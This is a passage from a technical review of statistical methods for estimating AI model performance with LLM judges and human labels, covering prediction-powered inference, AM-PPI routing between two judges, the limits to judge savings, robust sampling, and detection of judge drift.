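Suppose one judge is good at checking numbers and the other at checking wording, and half the items depend on each skill. Each judge has a typical residual of 0.1 on its own half and 0.5 on the other, and each costs 0.001. Either judge alone has an S of 0.3, and routing each item to the judge that is better at it lowers S to 0.1. This shrinks the interval from ± 2.11 to ± 1.05 with a budget of 600, and from ± 1.07 to ± 0.86 with a budget of 3,000. The gain is larger than in the running example, even though the judges are equally accurate on average and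 comparing their averages would show no reason to use both.

Averaging the two judges' scores on every item would help much less. If their errors are independent and balanced, the average has a typical residual of about 0.25 on every item, because it gives equal weight to one good score and one bad one.

Brawand and colleagues also conclude that routing helps even if two judges have the same price and the same accuracy. In the simulation behind this conclusion, each judge's score was the true label plus random noise, and the router was given each judge's actual error on each item. It could therefore pick whichever judge happened to be closer to the truth, which no real difficulty estimate can do. The oracle rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues had the same advantage. If the noise is random, the two judges have the same expected residual on every item, so a router has no basis for choosing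 between them.

The other cases in the simulation have less of this problem and agree with the formulas. When the second judge was more accurate at the same price, AM-PPI closely followed the results of that judge alone. When the second judge cost four times as much and was no more accurate, AM-PPI followed the results of the cheap judge. Mixing beat both judges over a middle range of budgets only when the second judge was both more expensive and more accurate.

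### A limit on what any judge can save

The running example favors the judges in that they are right 92% and 98% of the time, while only half of the outputs are good. A developer testing a new frontier model is often in the opposite position, because the model may be better at the task than any available judge.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can't save much in that case. Their setting has pass/fail labels, pass/fail verdicts and human labels on a uniformly random sample. PPI++ with the best weight is again the best unbiased method. Even with unlimited free verdicts, it is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of labels by

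1/(1 − ρ²),

which is the formula of Chaganty and colleagues for noiseless labels, with ρ as the correlation between label and verdict. Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The multiplier is therefore at most 2. In other words, the judge saves at most half of the labels.

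High agreement alone doesn't make a judge useful. Suppose the model answers 90% of the items correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right on 90%. A judge that passed every answer would reach the same agreement without giving any information about which answers are right. In the best case, all the judge's mistakes are right answers that it fails, so ρ² is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8. If it wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails, ρ² is 0.20 and the multiplier is only 1.25.

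The limit rises gradually as the judge improves. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, with ε below 1, the largest possible multiplier for PPI is 2/ε. With a judge that has a quarter of the model's error rate, PPI could thus do as well as having up to eight times as many labels. The result also covers judges that return probabilities, with agreement defined using recalibrated probabilities.

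Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible multiplier on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With pass/fail verdicts, it stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often well below 2. Using the judge's probabilities raised the multiplier, but it passed 2 only for models clearly weaker than the judge. These models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model under test, so it applies equally to a 2026 judge and a stronger 2026 model.

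In the running example, routing with a budget of 600 gives the same precision as 6.8 times as many labels without a judge. Suppose the evaluated model improves until 95% of its outputs are good, while the prices and both judges' error rates stay the same. Var(Y) falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, so labels alone become much more precise, but the judges' residuals don't shrink. With the weight kept at 1, routing then matches only 1.9 times as many labels without a judge.

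### Ways around the limit

The theorem assumes that the judge is no better than the model, that the labels are a uniform sample, and that the target is one model's average. An evaluator may be able to avoid these conditions.

Judging a task can be easier than doing it. For example, checking a summary against a patient's record may take less skill than writing a good summary. Dorner and colleagues accept this and add that a specialised judge with plenty of training data may outperform the model it evaluates.

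Labelling needn't be uniform either, which matters most for ASI and AM-PPI. Suppose again that a model and a judge are each right on 90% of items, but that all the judge's errors fall on a recognisable fifth of the items, where it is wrong half the time. Uniform labelling can save at most half of the labels. If nearly all the labels go to that fifth, the variance from missing labels is 0.02/π, where π is the average labelling probability, compared with 0.09/π for labels alone, so the multiplier is about 4.5. The judge is still no better than the model on average, but it is better on the other four fifths of the items.

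The evidence is mixed on how often such groups exist. Dorner and colleagues looked for them by calculating the multiplier separately for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. It never exceeded 2 when GPT-4 judged a stronger model. Even when a stronger model judged GPT-4, it exceeded 2 in only six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama 3.1 405B. But subject is a crude measure of difficulty, and using a model to predict the judge's error on each item might produce better groups.

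Records of how earlier models did on the same questions are a better guide. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, used such records to predict a new model's answers and to choose which questions to ask it. On two collections of benchmarks, their method matched the interval width of uniform sampling with as few as a fifth of the questions, but it needs a benchmark on which many models have already been tested. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model to guide the choice of questions for a larger one, and saved less. On a corrected version of MMLU, 144 labels gave the same error as 200 chosen uniformly.

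An evaluator can't multiply the gains from better sampling and from correcting the judge, because both use the same judge scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, separated these gains on three sets of human preferences between answers and on 19 question-answering systems. They grouped items into ten bins by judge score, labelled the same share of each bin, and took a weighted average of the human labels. Correcting this estimate with the judge's scores reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1.00 to 5.27% in their main comparisons, which would narrow a confidence interval by less than 3%. Their correction used a fixed weight in each bin, chosen with full knowledge of the labels, so an evaluator who has to estimate the correction weights would gain even less.

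The third condition fails when an evaluator compares two versions of a model. If both versions give the same answer to an item, that item adds nothing to the difference between them and needs no label. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) bases a test on this. If the versions disagree on 5% of items, at most 5% need labels, whether or not a judge is available. A judge can then direct the labels to the disagreements that look most suspicious, and a bad judge wastes money but doesn't make the result invalid.

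None of these methods removes the need for human labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) includes a theorem showing that, when ranking models, the evaluator has to keep collecting human judgments for the inference to stay reliable, because even a very accurate judge can't reproduce every individual human preference. A better judge lowers the rate of human judgments needed, but only a perfect judge would lower it to zero.

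## What have experiments with per-item routing found?

Brawand and colleagues tested AM-PPI on one synthetic dataset and three medical ones. Its intervals were up to 40% narrower than those from either judge alone, but the gain varied widely between experiments. Only one of the four experiments used language models as judges, and the other three used small statistical models.

### Four comparisons with a single judge

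Each experiment compared AM-PPI with two baselines: ASI with only the cheap judge and ASI with only the expensive one. Each method estimated a population average with a 90% interval, and the cost of a human label was set to 1. The original ASI gives the judge a fixed weight of 1, but Brawand and colleagues fitted the weights in both baselines, as AM-PPI does, which makes the baselines harder to beat.

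| Experiment | Judges | Price per item | Trials | How much narrower AM-PPI's interval was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic regression | Decision trees of depth 2 and 6 | 0.01 and a higher price | 200 | Narrower than both at middle budgets (no figure given) |
| MIMIC-III summaries | Language models with 30 and 120 billion parameters | 0.1 and a higher price | 1,000 | About 10% where the baselines cross |
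| Hypothyroidism | Boosted trees using 1 and 25 features | 0.15 each | 2,000 | About 40% at the lowest budget, 20% at the highest |
| VeriFact-BHC | Boosted trees using 4 and 17 features | 0.005 each | 1,000 | About 15% at the lowest budgets, nothing at high ones |

The experiment on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, comes closest to a real AI evaluation. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the part of each discharge summary that lists the patient's laboratory results on admission. Two NVIDIA models, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, then judged whether the summary agreed with the patient's record, and the goal was to estimate how often it did.

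The researchers created labels for these summaries without human annotators. They paired each summary with the original record, which counted as consistent, and with an altered copy, which counted as inconsistent. In the copy, they changed values by 10 to 20%, swapped test names or reversed the flags for abnormal results. They altered 15% of the entries in the hard version and 50% in the easy one. The labels are free, but a summary counts as correct even if GPT-OSS-120B made a mistake in it.

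The router estimated difficulty from 11 simple features, such as the length of the note and the number of measurements, without using the text itself. At the budget where the two baselines give equally wide intervals, AM-PPI's interval was about 10% narrower. When labels are scarce, matching this improvement with a single judge would take roughly 23% more labels. The running example shows a gain of about 20% at its crossover, but there the evaluator knows exactly which items are hard.

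The prices in the MIMIC-III experiment are less realistic than the judges. A verdict from the smaller model costs a tenth as much as a human label. If a label costs $3, that is 30 cents, about a hundred times the earlier estimate for a small judge. The researchers chose the larger model's price so that the baselines would cross at a fairly low budget. When labels are rare, the crossover budget is proportional to the judges' prices, so if both were a hundred times lower, the crossover budget would be too. The evaluator could then run the larger model on everything and lose little at any budget that pays for a useful number of labels. The 10% result shows that routing can work with real language models and crude features, but not that it would save money at actual prices.

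In the synthetic experiment, 70% of the 20,000 items are "easy", with labels that follow a straight line plus a little noise. The rest are "hard", with labels that follow a sine curve plus a lot of noise. AM-PPI had the narrowest interval at middle budgets and matched the better baseline elsewhere, as the formulas predict. The deeper tree can't help much on the hard items, because the noise is so large that even a perfect predictor would have a typical residual only about 9% smaller than that of a constant guess. Unlike in the running example, the advantage probably comes from the easy items, where a tree of depth 2 can give only four different scores.

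### Two judges at the same price

The largest gains came from an experiment on thyroid disease, in which both judges cost the same. One used only the Free Thyroxine Index, a blood measurement, and the other used all 25 features with fewer trees. They did about equally well on average but made mistakes on different patients. This resembles the earlier example, in which one judge is good at numbers and the other at wording.

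The 40% gain comes from the lowest budget the researchers considered workable. They started each method's curve where the budget covered the judges and at least seven human labels, so this gain may be based on little more than seven labels. An interval based on the normal approximation is unreliable with so few labels. The 20% gain at the highest budget is better evidence. The researchers also discarded healthy patients until half of those remaining had the disease, so the experiment doesn't show how routing performs when the condition is rare.

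VeriFact-BHC is a public dataset of 13,070 statements from accounts of patients' hospital stays, some written by doctors and some by a language model. Clinicians had checked each statement against the patient's record, and the goal was to estimate the share of statements that the record supports. Neither judge read the statements, although Brawand and colleagues present this as a second case of monitoring a language model. The cheap judge predicted the clinicians' verdict from three measures of length and a flag for the type of statement. The expensive one also used features such as the statement's position, the patient's length of stay and whether a human or a model had written the text. The gain was about 15% at the lowest budgets and disappeared at high ones. Brawand and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to difficulty estimates that were less accurate than in the thyroid experiment.

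In both of these experiments, and in the synthetic one, the router estimated difficulty from all the features that the judges used. The experiments counted the cost of reading the features for the judges but not for the router. An evaluator could therefore fit a good predictor to the features and run it on every item at no cost. With AI judges, the router usually has much less information than the judge. This was also true in the MIMIC-III experiment, where the gain was smaller than in the other two medical experiments.

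In the synthetic experiment, all three methods had coverage of at least 90% at every budget. For the medical datasets, Brawand and colleagues plot coverage against the 90% target but don't discuss it.

### The mechanism study

To find out where the gains come from, Brawand and colleagues ran a simpler simulation with 10,000 items, 2,000 of them in the test set. Each judge's score was the true label plus independent random noise. They varied the judges' accuracy and prices across six panels, with total budgets from 20 to 150, and averaged the results of ten random draws at each budget.

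| Panel | Judges | Result for AM-PPI |
|---|---|---|
| a | Same accuracy, same price; items may go to both | Narrower than both baselines |
| b | As in a, but only one judge per item | About the same gain as in a |
| c | Same price; second judge has 30% of the first one's noise | Follows the more accurate judge |
| d | Same accuracy; prices of 0.01 and 0.04 | Follows the cheaper judge |
| e | Second judge has 30% of the noise and costs four times as much | Narrower than both at middle budgets |
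| f | Random choice of judge for every item | No better than the baselines |

Panels c, d and e agree with the formulas in the previous section. In panel b the two judges are statistically identical, so real routing would be worthless. The router still shows a large gain, but only because it knows each judge's exact error on each item. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the smaller of the two is on average 41% smaller than a single judge's typical error, and when labels are scarce, the interval narrows by the same percentage. The fitted weights reduce this advantage somewhat, because they make part of the residual common to both judges.

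Panel a also includes a gain that an evaluator could obtain in practice, because averaging two judges with independent noise halves the noise variance without a difficulty estimate. The study can't show how large this gain is, since the results with and without the pair of judges look alike once the router has the exact errors.

Brawand and colleagues report that random routing in panel f made AM-PPI match the single-judge baselines "exactly". AM-PPI could match both baselines only if they coincide, so the judges in this panel were presumably identical. Picking at random between identical judges amounts to using one of them. The panel confirms that the gain depends on the routing decision, but it doesn't measure how much worse random routing performs when the judges differ.

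Some of the budgets in panel d are too small for the method. Running the expensive judge on 2,000 items costs 80, which already exceeds a budget of 50. The simulation still produced an interval at that budget because the code gives every item at least a 0.01 probability of being labeled, regardless of the budget, so the method spends about 100. Brawand and colleagues call the resulting flat stretch of the curve a numerical artifact and exclude budgets that are too small from the main experiments.

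A milder form of the problem may remain in those experiments. The VeriFact-BHC test set has about 3,270 items. At a budget of 50, running one judge on every item costs 16 and leaves enough for 34 labels, but the minimum labeling probability of one in a hundred already requires 33, so almost nothing is left for targeting. In the paper's formulas, the search for μ does not account for this minimum, so a method that would otherwise label some items with a lower probability would exceed its budget. The excess would differ between methods and would be largest at the lowest budgets, where AM-PPI's advantage was also greatest.

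### What the baselines leave open

The comparison with single judges shows whether an evaluator who now uses one judge should add a router, but not whether routing is the best way to use two judges.

The most obvious missing baseline is ASI with both judges on every item and a fitted weight for each. On VeriFact-BHC, the second judge would cost as much as 16 more labels, a small part of most budgets tested. AM-PPI can send an item to both judges and combine their scores, which neither baseline can do, so routing may not be the only source of its advantage. Brawand and colleagues argue that it is, because they gave the baselines fitted weights. In the thyroid experiment, where the judges make different mistakes, some of the 40% could come from combining scores rather than from choosing between judges.

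Brawand and colleagues cite MultiPPI but don't compare AM-PPI with it either. In the running example, MultiPPI gives ± 1.41 points. AM-PPI is more precise if the evaluator knows which items are hard (± 1.27) and clearly less precise if the evaluator can't tell (about ± 1.9). Real difficulty estimates lie in between. A direct comparison on the MIMIC-III data would show whether 11 crude features predict difficulty well enough for AM-PPI to be more precise than MultiPPI, and it would need no new labels.

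Brawand and colleagues also say that AM-PPI at worst matches the better single judge, and they advise practitioners to use AM-PPI by default. That worst case holds only with optimal settings. A router with poor estimates can do worse than either judge, and the only deliberately poor router these experiments tested was the random choice in panel f.

### The labels outside the budget

The budgets in these experiments exclude the burn-in labels, which Brawand and colleagues assume the evaluator already has. On VeriFact-BHC, the burn-in set contains about 3,270 labelled statements, while the budgets range from 50 to 500. Training the two judges used another 6,535 labels.

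The average of the burn-in labels is itself an estimate of the quantity that the evaluator wants. Its 90% interval is at most

1.645 × √(0.25 / 3,270) = ± 1.4 points.

By contrast, a budget of 500 covers one judge and about 484 labels, which on their own give an interval of up to ± 3.7 points. A budget of 50 leaves 34 labels and an interval of up to ± 14 points. Judges and routing narrow these intervals, but there is little to gain, because an evaluator with the burn-in labels would have had a precise answer before spending anything.

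The same is true of all four experiments. In each one, the burn-in set and the test set are equal-sized random parts of the same dataset. AM-PPI's variance can't fall below Var(Y) divided by the number of test items, however much the evaluator spends, because that is the variance from labelling every test item. The burn-in average already has this variance. So at every budget in every experiment, the burn-in labels alone would have given an interval for the population average at least as narrow as AM-PPI's, apart from chance differences between the two sets. Pooling the burn-in labels with 500 new labels on VeriFact-BHC would shrink the interval only from ± 1.4 to ± 1.3.

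Even so, there is a good reason to keep old labels out of the estimate. Suppose a hospital checked 3,270 statements last year and has since changed the model that writes them. The old average describes the old model, and if the true rate has moved by only 1.4 points, the old 90% interval would contain the new rate only about half the time. The old data wouldn't show this. The same labels could still help with routing. Long notes may be as hard for the cheap judge as they were before, and if they aren't, the interval becomes wider but stays valid. Using old labels to choose the routing settings therefore requires much weaker assumptions than using them in the estimate.

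This argument justifies the design of AM-PPI, but the experiments don't test it. A random split draws the burn-in and test sets from the same population, and in that case an evaluator should pool the labels. A more informative experiment would take the burn-in labels from one model or hospital and the test items from another. Brawand and colleagues also used only one burn-in size per dataset, so there is no evidence on whether a few hundred labels are enough to learn a useful router, which is the first thing an evaluator who has to buy those labels needs to know.

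Other researchers have handled this accounting differently. Liu and colleagues compared fixed rules for allocating labels with rules learned from a pilot sample, using the same total number of labels for each. According to Wu and colleagues, the initial estimation of residuals is one stage where adaptive labelling can lose its advantage. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), which adjusts a language-model judge to match human ratings, excludes calibration and training labels from the budget, as AM-PPI does. One of its comparisons shows why calibration labels are valuable. With a tenth of the items labelled uniformly, the uncalibrated judge, Qwen2.5-7B, raised the effective number of labels by 2% on one task and lowered it by 40% on another.

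*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) estimates dollar totals from administrative texts that AI readers interpret differently. It reports results from some designs that count every label against the budget separately from a comparison on 651 texts that assumes a calibrated predictor is already available. The paper calls this comparison a "conditional diagnostic" because of that assumption. In the comparison, choosing texts by both dollar amount and predicted uncertainty gave an error 26 to 30% lower than choosing by dollar amount alone, for about the same number of words read.

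That experiment also drops an assumption of AM-PPI, that every human label costs the same. It uses the number of words in a text as the price of checking it. The square-root rule then becomes

π proportional to √(r / label price),

so an item that takes four times as long to check should get a label half as often, if its expected squared residual is the same. Hospital records vary greatly in length, and a router for them would need the same adjustment.

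### Related experiments with several judges

No independent replication of AM-PPI appears to have come out by early December 2026, and the paper doesn't link to its code. In the most similar experiments, other teams routed items among several judges for somewhat different purposes.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) reports the most encouraging result with commercial language models. Its method is meant to label a whole dataset with as few expert labels as possible while keeping the average error below a chosen limit with high probability. Using GPT-4o alone saved about 14% of the cost of expert labels, and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved about 8%. Routing each item to one of the two saved about 42%. With the cost of the models' answers included, routing still saved more than twice as much as GPT-4o alone and more than three times as much as Claude alone.

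These savings don't translate directly into narrower intervals. When the goal is a dataset of correct labels, every undetected mistake counts against the error limit, whereas an evaluator estimating an average can leave many mistakes in place and correct for them with a few random checks. The result still suggests that two strong language models of similar quality can differ enough in their strengths for a router to benefit. AM-PPI's experiments show this only for small statistical models.

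*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) divides a budget among item-judge pairs whose scores differ in how noisy they are. The algorithm uses some of its queries to estimate the noise levels. On synthetic and real data, it did better than spreading the queries evenly, and as the budget grew, its results quickly approached those of an oracle given the noise levels. The code is public. Unlike AM-PPI, the algorithm can query the same judge about the same item repeatedly. Repetition averages out random noise but can't remove errors the judge makes every time, which PPI corrects with human labels.

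*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) covers an earlier decision about which judges to put on a panel. It uses validation data to sort candidates into copies of judges already on the panel, complements that help on most items, and specialists that help only on some. Complements then score every item, specialists score only the items where they help, and the procedure stops adding judges when another isn't worth its cost. It reduces the risk of error in the panel's output for a given cost but doesn't produce a confidence interval for an average. An evaluator could still use it to shorten the list of judges before calibrating AM-PPI, which needs a separate difficulty model for every set of judges it considers.

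## What happens when the difficulty estimates are wrong or out of date?

Wrong difficulty estimates leave the estimated average unbiased, but they can widen its confidence interval so much that the evaluator would have done better without a judge. The judge's errors still cancel on average as long as each item has a known, positive probability of getting a human label. The interval's width, however, depends on how often humans check the items that the judge gets wrong.

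### Swapping easy and hard

Take the cheap judge again, with a budget of 600 and 10,000 items. Suppose the difficulty model has the two kinds of item the wrong way round, so the evaluator expects a typical residual of 0.5 on easy items and 0.1 on hard ones. The expected average is then 0.38, and the square-root rule gives

- easy items: π = 0.059 × 0.5/0.38 = 0.0776
- hard items: π = 0.059 × 0.1/0.38 = 0.0155

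The true variance per item is

0.25 + 0.7 × 0.01 × (1/0.0776 − 1) + 0.3 × 0.25 × (1/0.0155 − 1) = 5.1,

and the 90% interval is ± 3.7 points.

| Labelling rule | Labels on easy items | Labels on hard items | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right estimates | 188 | 402 | ± 1.6 points |
| Right estimates, averaged with the uniform rate | 300 | 290 | ± 1.7 |
| Uniform | 413 | 177 | ± 2.1 |
| Swapped estimates, averaged with the uniform rate | 478 | 112 | ± 2.5 |
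| No judge, 600 labels | 420 | 180 | ± 3.4 |
| Swapped estimates | 543 | 47 | ± 3.7 |

Almost all the damage comes from the hard items. If the judge returns only pass or fail, it is wrong on 750 of them, and under the swapped rule humans see about 12 of those errors. Each error they see has a weight of 64 and moves the result by 0.64 points, so finding 9 or 15 instead of 12 shifts the result by about two points. With the right difficulty estimates, humans see about 100 of the errors, and each moves the result by less than 0.1 points.

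Milder mistakes widen the interval much less. Multiplying every difficulty estimate by the same factor changes nothing, because the probabilities are rescaled to fit the budget. If each estimate is within a factor k of the true typical residual, the average of r/π is at most (k + 1/k)²/4 times its lowest possible value. For k = 2 that is 1.56, so the interval is at most 25% wider than the best possible one.

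Averaging each item's labeling probability with the uniform rate limits the loss of precision even when the difficulty estimates are useless. No probability can then fall below half the uniform rate, so the variance from missing labels can at most roughly double. In the example, the interval can't exceed ± 2.8 points, which is still narrower than the interval without a judge.

### Rare labels with large weights

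A few items whose difficulty is badly underestimated can also make the interval miss the true value more often than it should. Suppose the difficulty estimates are right except on 300 items that look trivially easy and so get a labelling probability of 0.001. The judge wrongly passes half of them, which raises its average by 1.5 points. A human label on one of these 150 errors would count 1,000 times and lower the estimate by 10 points.

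In 86% of evaluations, no human sees any of the 150 errors, and the estimate is on average 1.5 points too high. In the rest, it is typically at least 8.5 points too low. The two cases average out over many evaluations, so the estimate is unbiased, but this doesn't help someone who runs the evaluation once. The interval doesn't reveal the problem either, because the evaluator computes it from the observed contributions. If the other items give a standard error of one point, the coverage of a nominal 90% interval falls to about 62%.

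Setting a minimum labelling probability of 0.01 would require about three more labels. Each error would then move the estimate by one point, the chance of missing every error would fall to 22%, and coverage would rise to about 87%. Brawand and colleagues set their minimum of 0.01 to keep the variance estimate numerically stable. The same problem lowered ASI's coverage on the card-fraud data that Wu and colleagues analysed.

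The evaluator has to apply the floor before the draw. Drawing with a probability of 0.001 and then capping the weight at 100 would correct only a tenth of the judge's leniency on these items. *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) makes the general point that clipping heavy weights changes the quantity being estimated.

### Intervals from few labels

The normal approximation needs enough labelled errors, which a large number of labels doesn't guarantee. Even with the right difficulty estimates, the 188 labels on easy items find only about two of the judge's 70 errors there, and in one evaluation in seven they find none.

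The estimate itself can be sound in small samples. Chen and colleagues prove that plain PPI is unbiased at every sample size. The trouble begins when the evaluator uses the same few labels to choose the judge's weight and to compute the interval. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out the exact variance of PPI++ when unlabelled items are unlimited. For normally distributed data, it beats n labels alone only if the correlation between judge and label exceeds

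1/√(n − 2).

With 20 labels the threshold is 0.24. It rises to 0.35 if the evaluator splits the labels in half and chooses the weight for each half using the other. The usual variance formula always reports a smaller variance than for labels alone, even when the true variance is larger. On protein data with a correlation of 0.81, intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time. Splitting the labels removed most of the gap in coverage between these intervals and those from labels alone.

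Training the predictor itself on the same labels is worse. In a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 58% of the time when a tenth of the items had labels. Using separate labels for training and correction mostly fixed this. AM-PPI's separate burn-in set avoids both forms of reuse.

Several teams treat results from fewer than around 15 to 20 labels as unreliable. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that its formulas matched simulations except with fewer than 20 labels. The software presented in Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not report statistics from fewer than 15. The AM-PPI experiments used as few as seven. With seven labels, the correct standard-error multiplier for a plain average of normally distributed values is 1.94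 instead of 1.645, and heavily weighted residuals are not normally distributed.

The bootstrap, which resamples the data, is a common alternative to the normal formula, but Arawjo found its intervals too narrow in nearly all simulations with fewer than 100 items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also found that bootstrap intervals performed poorly, and recommends Bayesian intervals or frequentist methods suited to small samples. These recommendations are for ordinary averages, so they don't directly solve the problem of unequal labelling probabilities.

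*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) describes a method that does allow for unequal probabilities. For each possible value of the average, an imaginary gambler bets against it as the data arrive, at odds that are fair if the value is correct. A 90% interval contains every value for which the gambler's money hasn't grown tenfold. The interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the true average at any sample size.

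Even with well-chosen bets, an interval with this guarantee is roughly one and a half times as wide as the normal one. The method also limits the stakes when labelling probabilities are low, so that the gambler can't go into debt. For an average near one half, a labelling probability of 0.01 restricts each stake to about 0.5% of the usual maximum, so evidence accumulates slowly.

### Robust sampling

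Mixing the difficulty-based rate equally with the uniform rate is a crude precaution. It loses some precision when the difficulty estimates are good and protects only partly when they are bad. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Puheng Li, Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès use data to decide how far to trust the estimates.

They connect the targeted rule to the uniform one by a path along which the expected number of labels stays constant. A number ρ marks the position, with 0 for fully targeted and 1 for uniform. Two of the paths they consider are

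- linear: (1 − ρ) × targeted probability + ρ × uniform probability
- geometric: targeted probability^(1−ρ) × uniform probability^ρ, rescaled to meet the budget.

Only the average of r/π depends on ρ, so the evaluator fits a model of the squared residual, ê², and searches a grid for the ρ that minimises the average of ê²/π. However, if the targeted rule already labels in proportion to ê, the search always returns ρ = 0, because it relies on the same difficulty estimates as the rule and can't detect errors in them.

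The remedy is to assume that ê² may be wrong. For each ρ, the evaluator finds the errors in ê² that would do the most harm, subject to a limit c on the square root of their sum of squares, and then picks the ρ with the best worst case. For a given rule, the worst errors add

(c/n) × √(sum of 1/π² over all items)

to the average being minimised. The robust step is therefore a penalty on small labelling probabilities, and as c grows it pushes the rule towards uniform labelling. Cross-validation sets c.

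Li, Zrnic and Candès prove that if the chosen ρ converges to the best one, the large-sample variance is no higher than at either end of the path. In the swapped example, the best point is the uniform end, at ± 2.1 points. But the proof that ρ converges requires the error model to become accurate, so the theorem doesn't cover estimates that stay wrong. The penalty is meant for that case, but they acknowledge that a poorly chosen limit can leave the rule too close to uniform or too far from it.

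The experiments still support the method. One used the Pew survey from the original ASI tests and counted burn-in labels against the budget. Targeting did much worse than uniform labelling when the burn-in set was small and better when it was large. The robust rule did at least as well as both at every burn-in size, and moved away from uniform labelling as the burn-in set grew. Census data on age and income gave a similar result. Coverage stayed close to the nominal 90% over 500 trials.

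A test closer to AI judging used GPT-4o, which annotated texts for political bias, politeness and misinformation and stated its confidence. The targeted rule set each item's probability of being labelled in proportion to one minus that confidence. Overconfident answers therefore got tiny probabilities, which often made the intervals very wide. Robust sampling was essentially never worse than uniform or targeted labelling, and it was sometimes much better than both.

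The paper plots most gains without giving numbers, but it does give them for one simulation with 7,000 items and 1,400 labels. The difficulty estimates ranked two regions correctly but overstated the contrast between them as five to one instead of two to one. Targeting with these estimates made the 1,400 labels only as informative as 1,213 uniformly chosen ones, which corresponds to an interval about 7% wider than under uniform labelling. The robust rule made them as informative as 1,491, which corresponds to an interval about 3% narrower.

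The geometric path is well suited to rules that exaggerate the differences between items. If a rule labels items in proportion to a pass/fail judge's error rate, the rule halfway along the path labels them in proportion to the square root of that rate, which is optimal. This may partly explain why the geometric path did best on the Pew survey, where the targeted rule used min(p, 1 − p).

### What a robust router would need

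A router with wrong estimates also wastes money on judges. Suppose the evaluator in the running example has both judges and again confuses easy items with hard ones. The 7,000 easy items go to the expensive judge, which is no better on them than the cheap one, and the hard items go to the cheap judge. The judges cost 353, leaving enough for 247 labels instead of 443, and most of these labels go to easy items. The interval is ± 3.9 points, compared with ± 1.3 with correct routing.

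Robust labelling alone can't fix this. Spreading the 247 labels uniformly gives ± 3.1, while the cheap judge with uniform labelling would give ± 2.1. A robust router therefore needs a fallback policy that covers both the choice of judges and the labelling probabilities. Brawand and colleagues leave robust versions of AM-PPI to future work. They also give no bound like the one Cowen-Breen and colleagues derived for the harm from a wrong covariance matrix in MultiPPI.

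The burn-in set makes a simple check possible. The evaluator can hold back part of it and, for each policy that meets the budget, compute the average of

(actual residual)² × (1/π − 1).

This uses the judges' actual errors instead of the model's predictions of them. In the example, it would average about 5.3 for the swapped router and 1.3 for the cheap judge with uniform labelling. The comparison is noisy when there are few held-back labels, so the evaluator should choose routing only if it is clearly better.

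Once the evaluation is running, the data no longer show how the other judge would have scored each item. The evaluator can buy that missing score for items that have a human label. With correct routing in the running example, this adds about 239 expensive verdicts on easy items, which cost 12 in total, or 2% of the budget. The evaluator should use the extra scores only to calibrate later rounds, because choosing among judges after seeing the label would bias the current estimate.

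### When items or judges change

Difficulty estimates go out of date when the evaluated system, its users or a judge changes. A change before the evaluation starts affects only the width of the confidence interval.

A provider may also update the judge without notice partway through the evaluation. The errors still cancel if each item keeps the score it received before the draw. But suppose the evaluator runs the updated judge again on the labelled items only, and the new version passes three percentage points more of them. The formula then adds the old scores and subtracts the new ones, so the estimate is three points too low. Storing every score with the judge's version prevents this.

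In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) detects such updates by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items. The items and labels stay the same, so only a change in the judge can shift the gap between its scores and the human labels. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. After a switch to a stricter prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

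Repeated checking needs a method designed for it. Li found that an ordinary significance test, rerun on a rolling window with each new score, raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. An evaluator who keeps buying labels until a normal-theory interval looks narrow enough has a similar problem. Csillag and colleagues' betting intervals can remain valid under continual checking. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers the same kind of guarantee for language-model judgments with human audits.

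Fixed anchors can't show that new items have become harder for an unchanged judge. *PromptOps* (2026) also treats this as a form of judge drift, and found that repeatedly revising the judge's prompt could restore its agreement with humans, although the best timing depended on the judge and the cost. Detecting this drift requires labels on current items, which AM-PPI collects anyway. For each judge, the evaluator can weight each squared residual by 1/π and compare the average with the difficulty model's prediction. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) provides a warning without labels on the current items, by flagging an evaluation when many of the judge's scores fall outside the range seen in the labelled data.

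*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes such monitoring in a deployed system. Each week, people label about 300 explanations, with extra weight on newer catalogue items, where drift is most likely. If the judge's agreement with the majority label falls more than two standard deviations below the average human rater's, the team retunes the judge and reviews the new instructions before using them. At that rate, two weeks of monitoring would use up the running example's budget.

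Recalibrating the router during an evaluation need not bias the estimate. The evaluator can update the router with all earlier labels, provided they fix each new item's judge and labelling probability before the random draw that decides whether to label it.

### Subgroups with few labels

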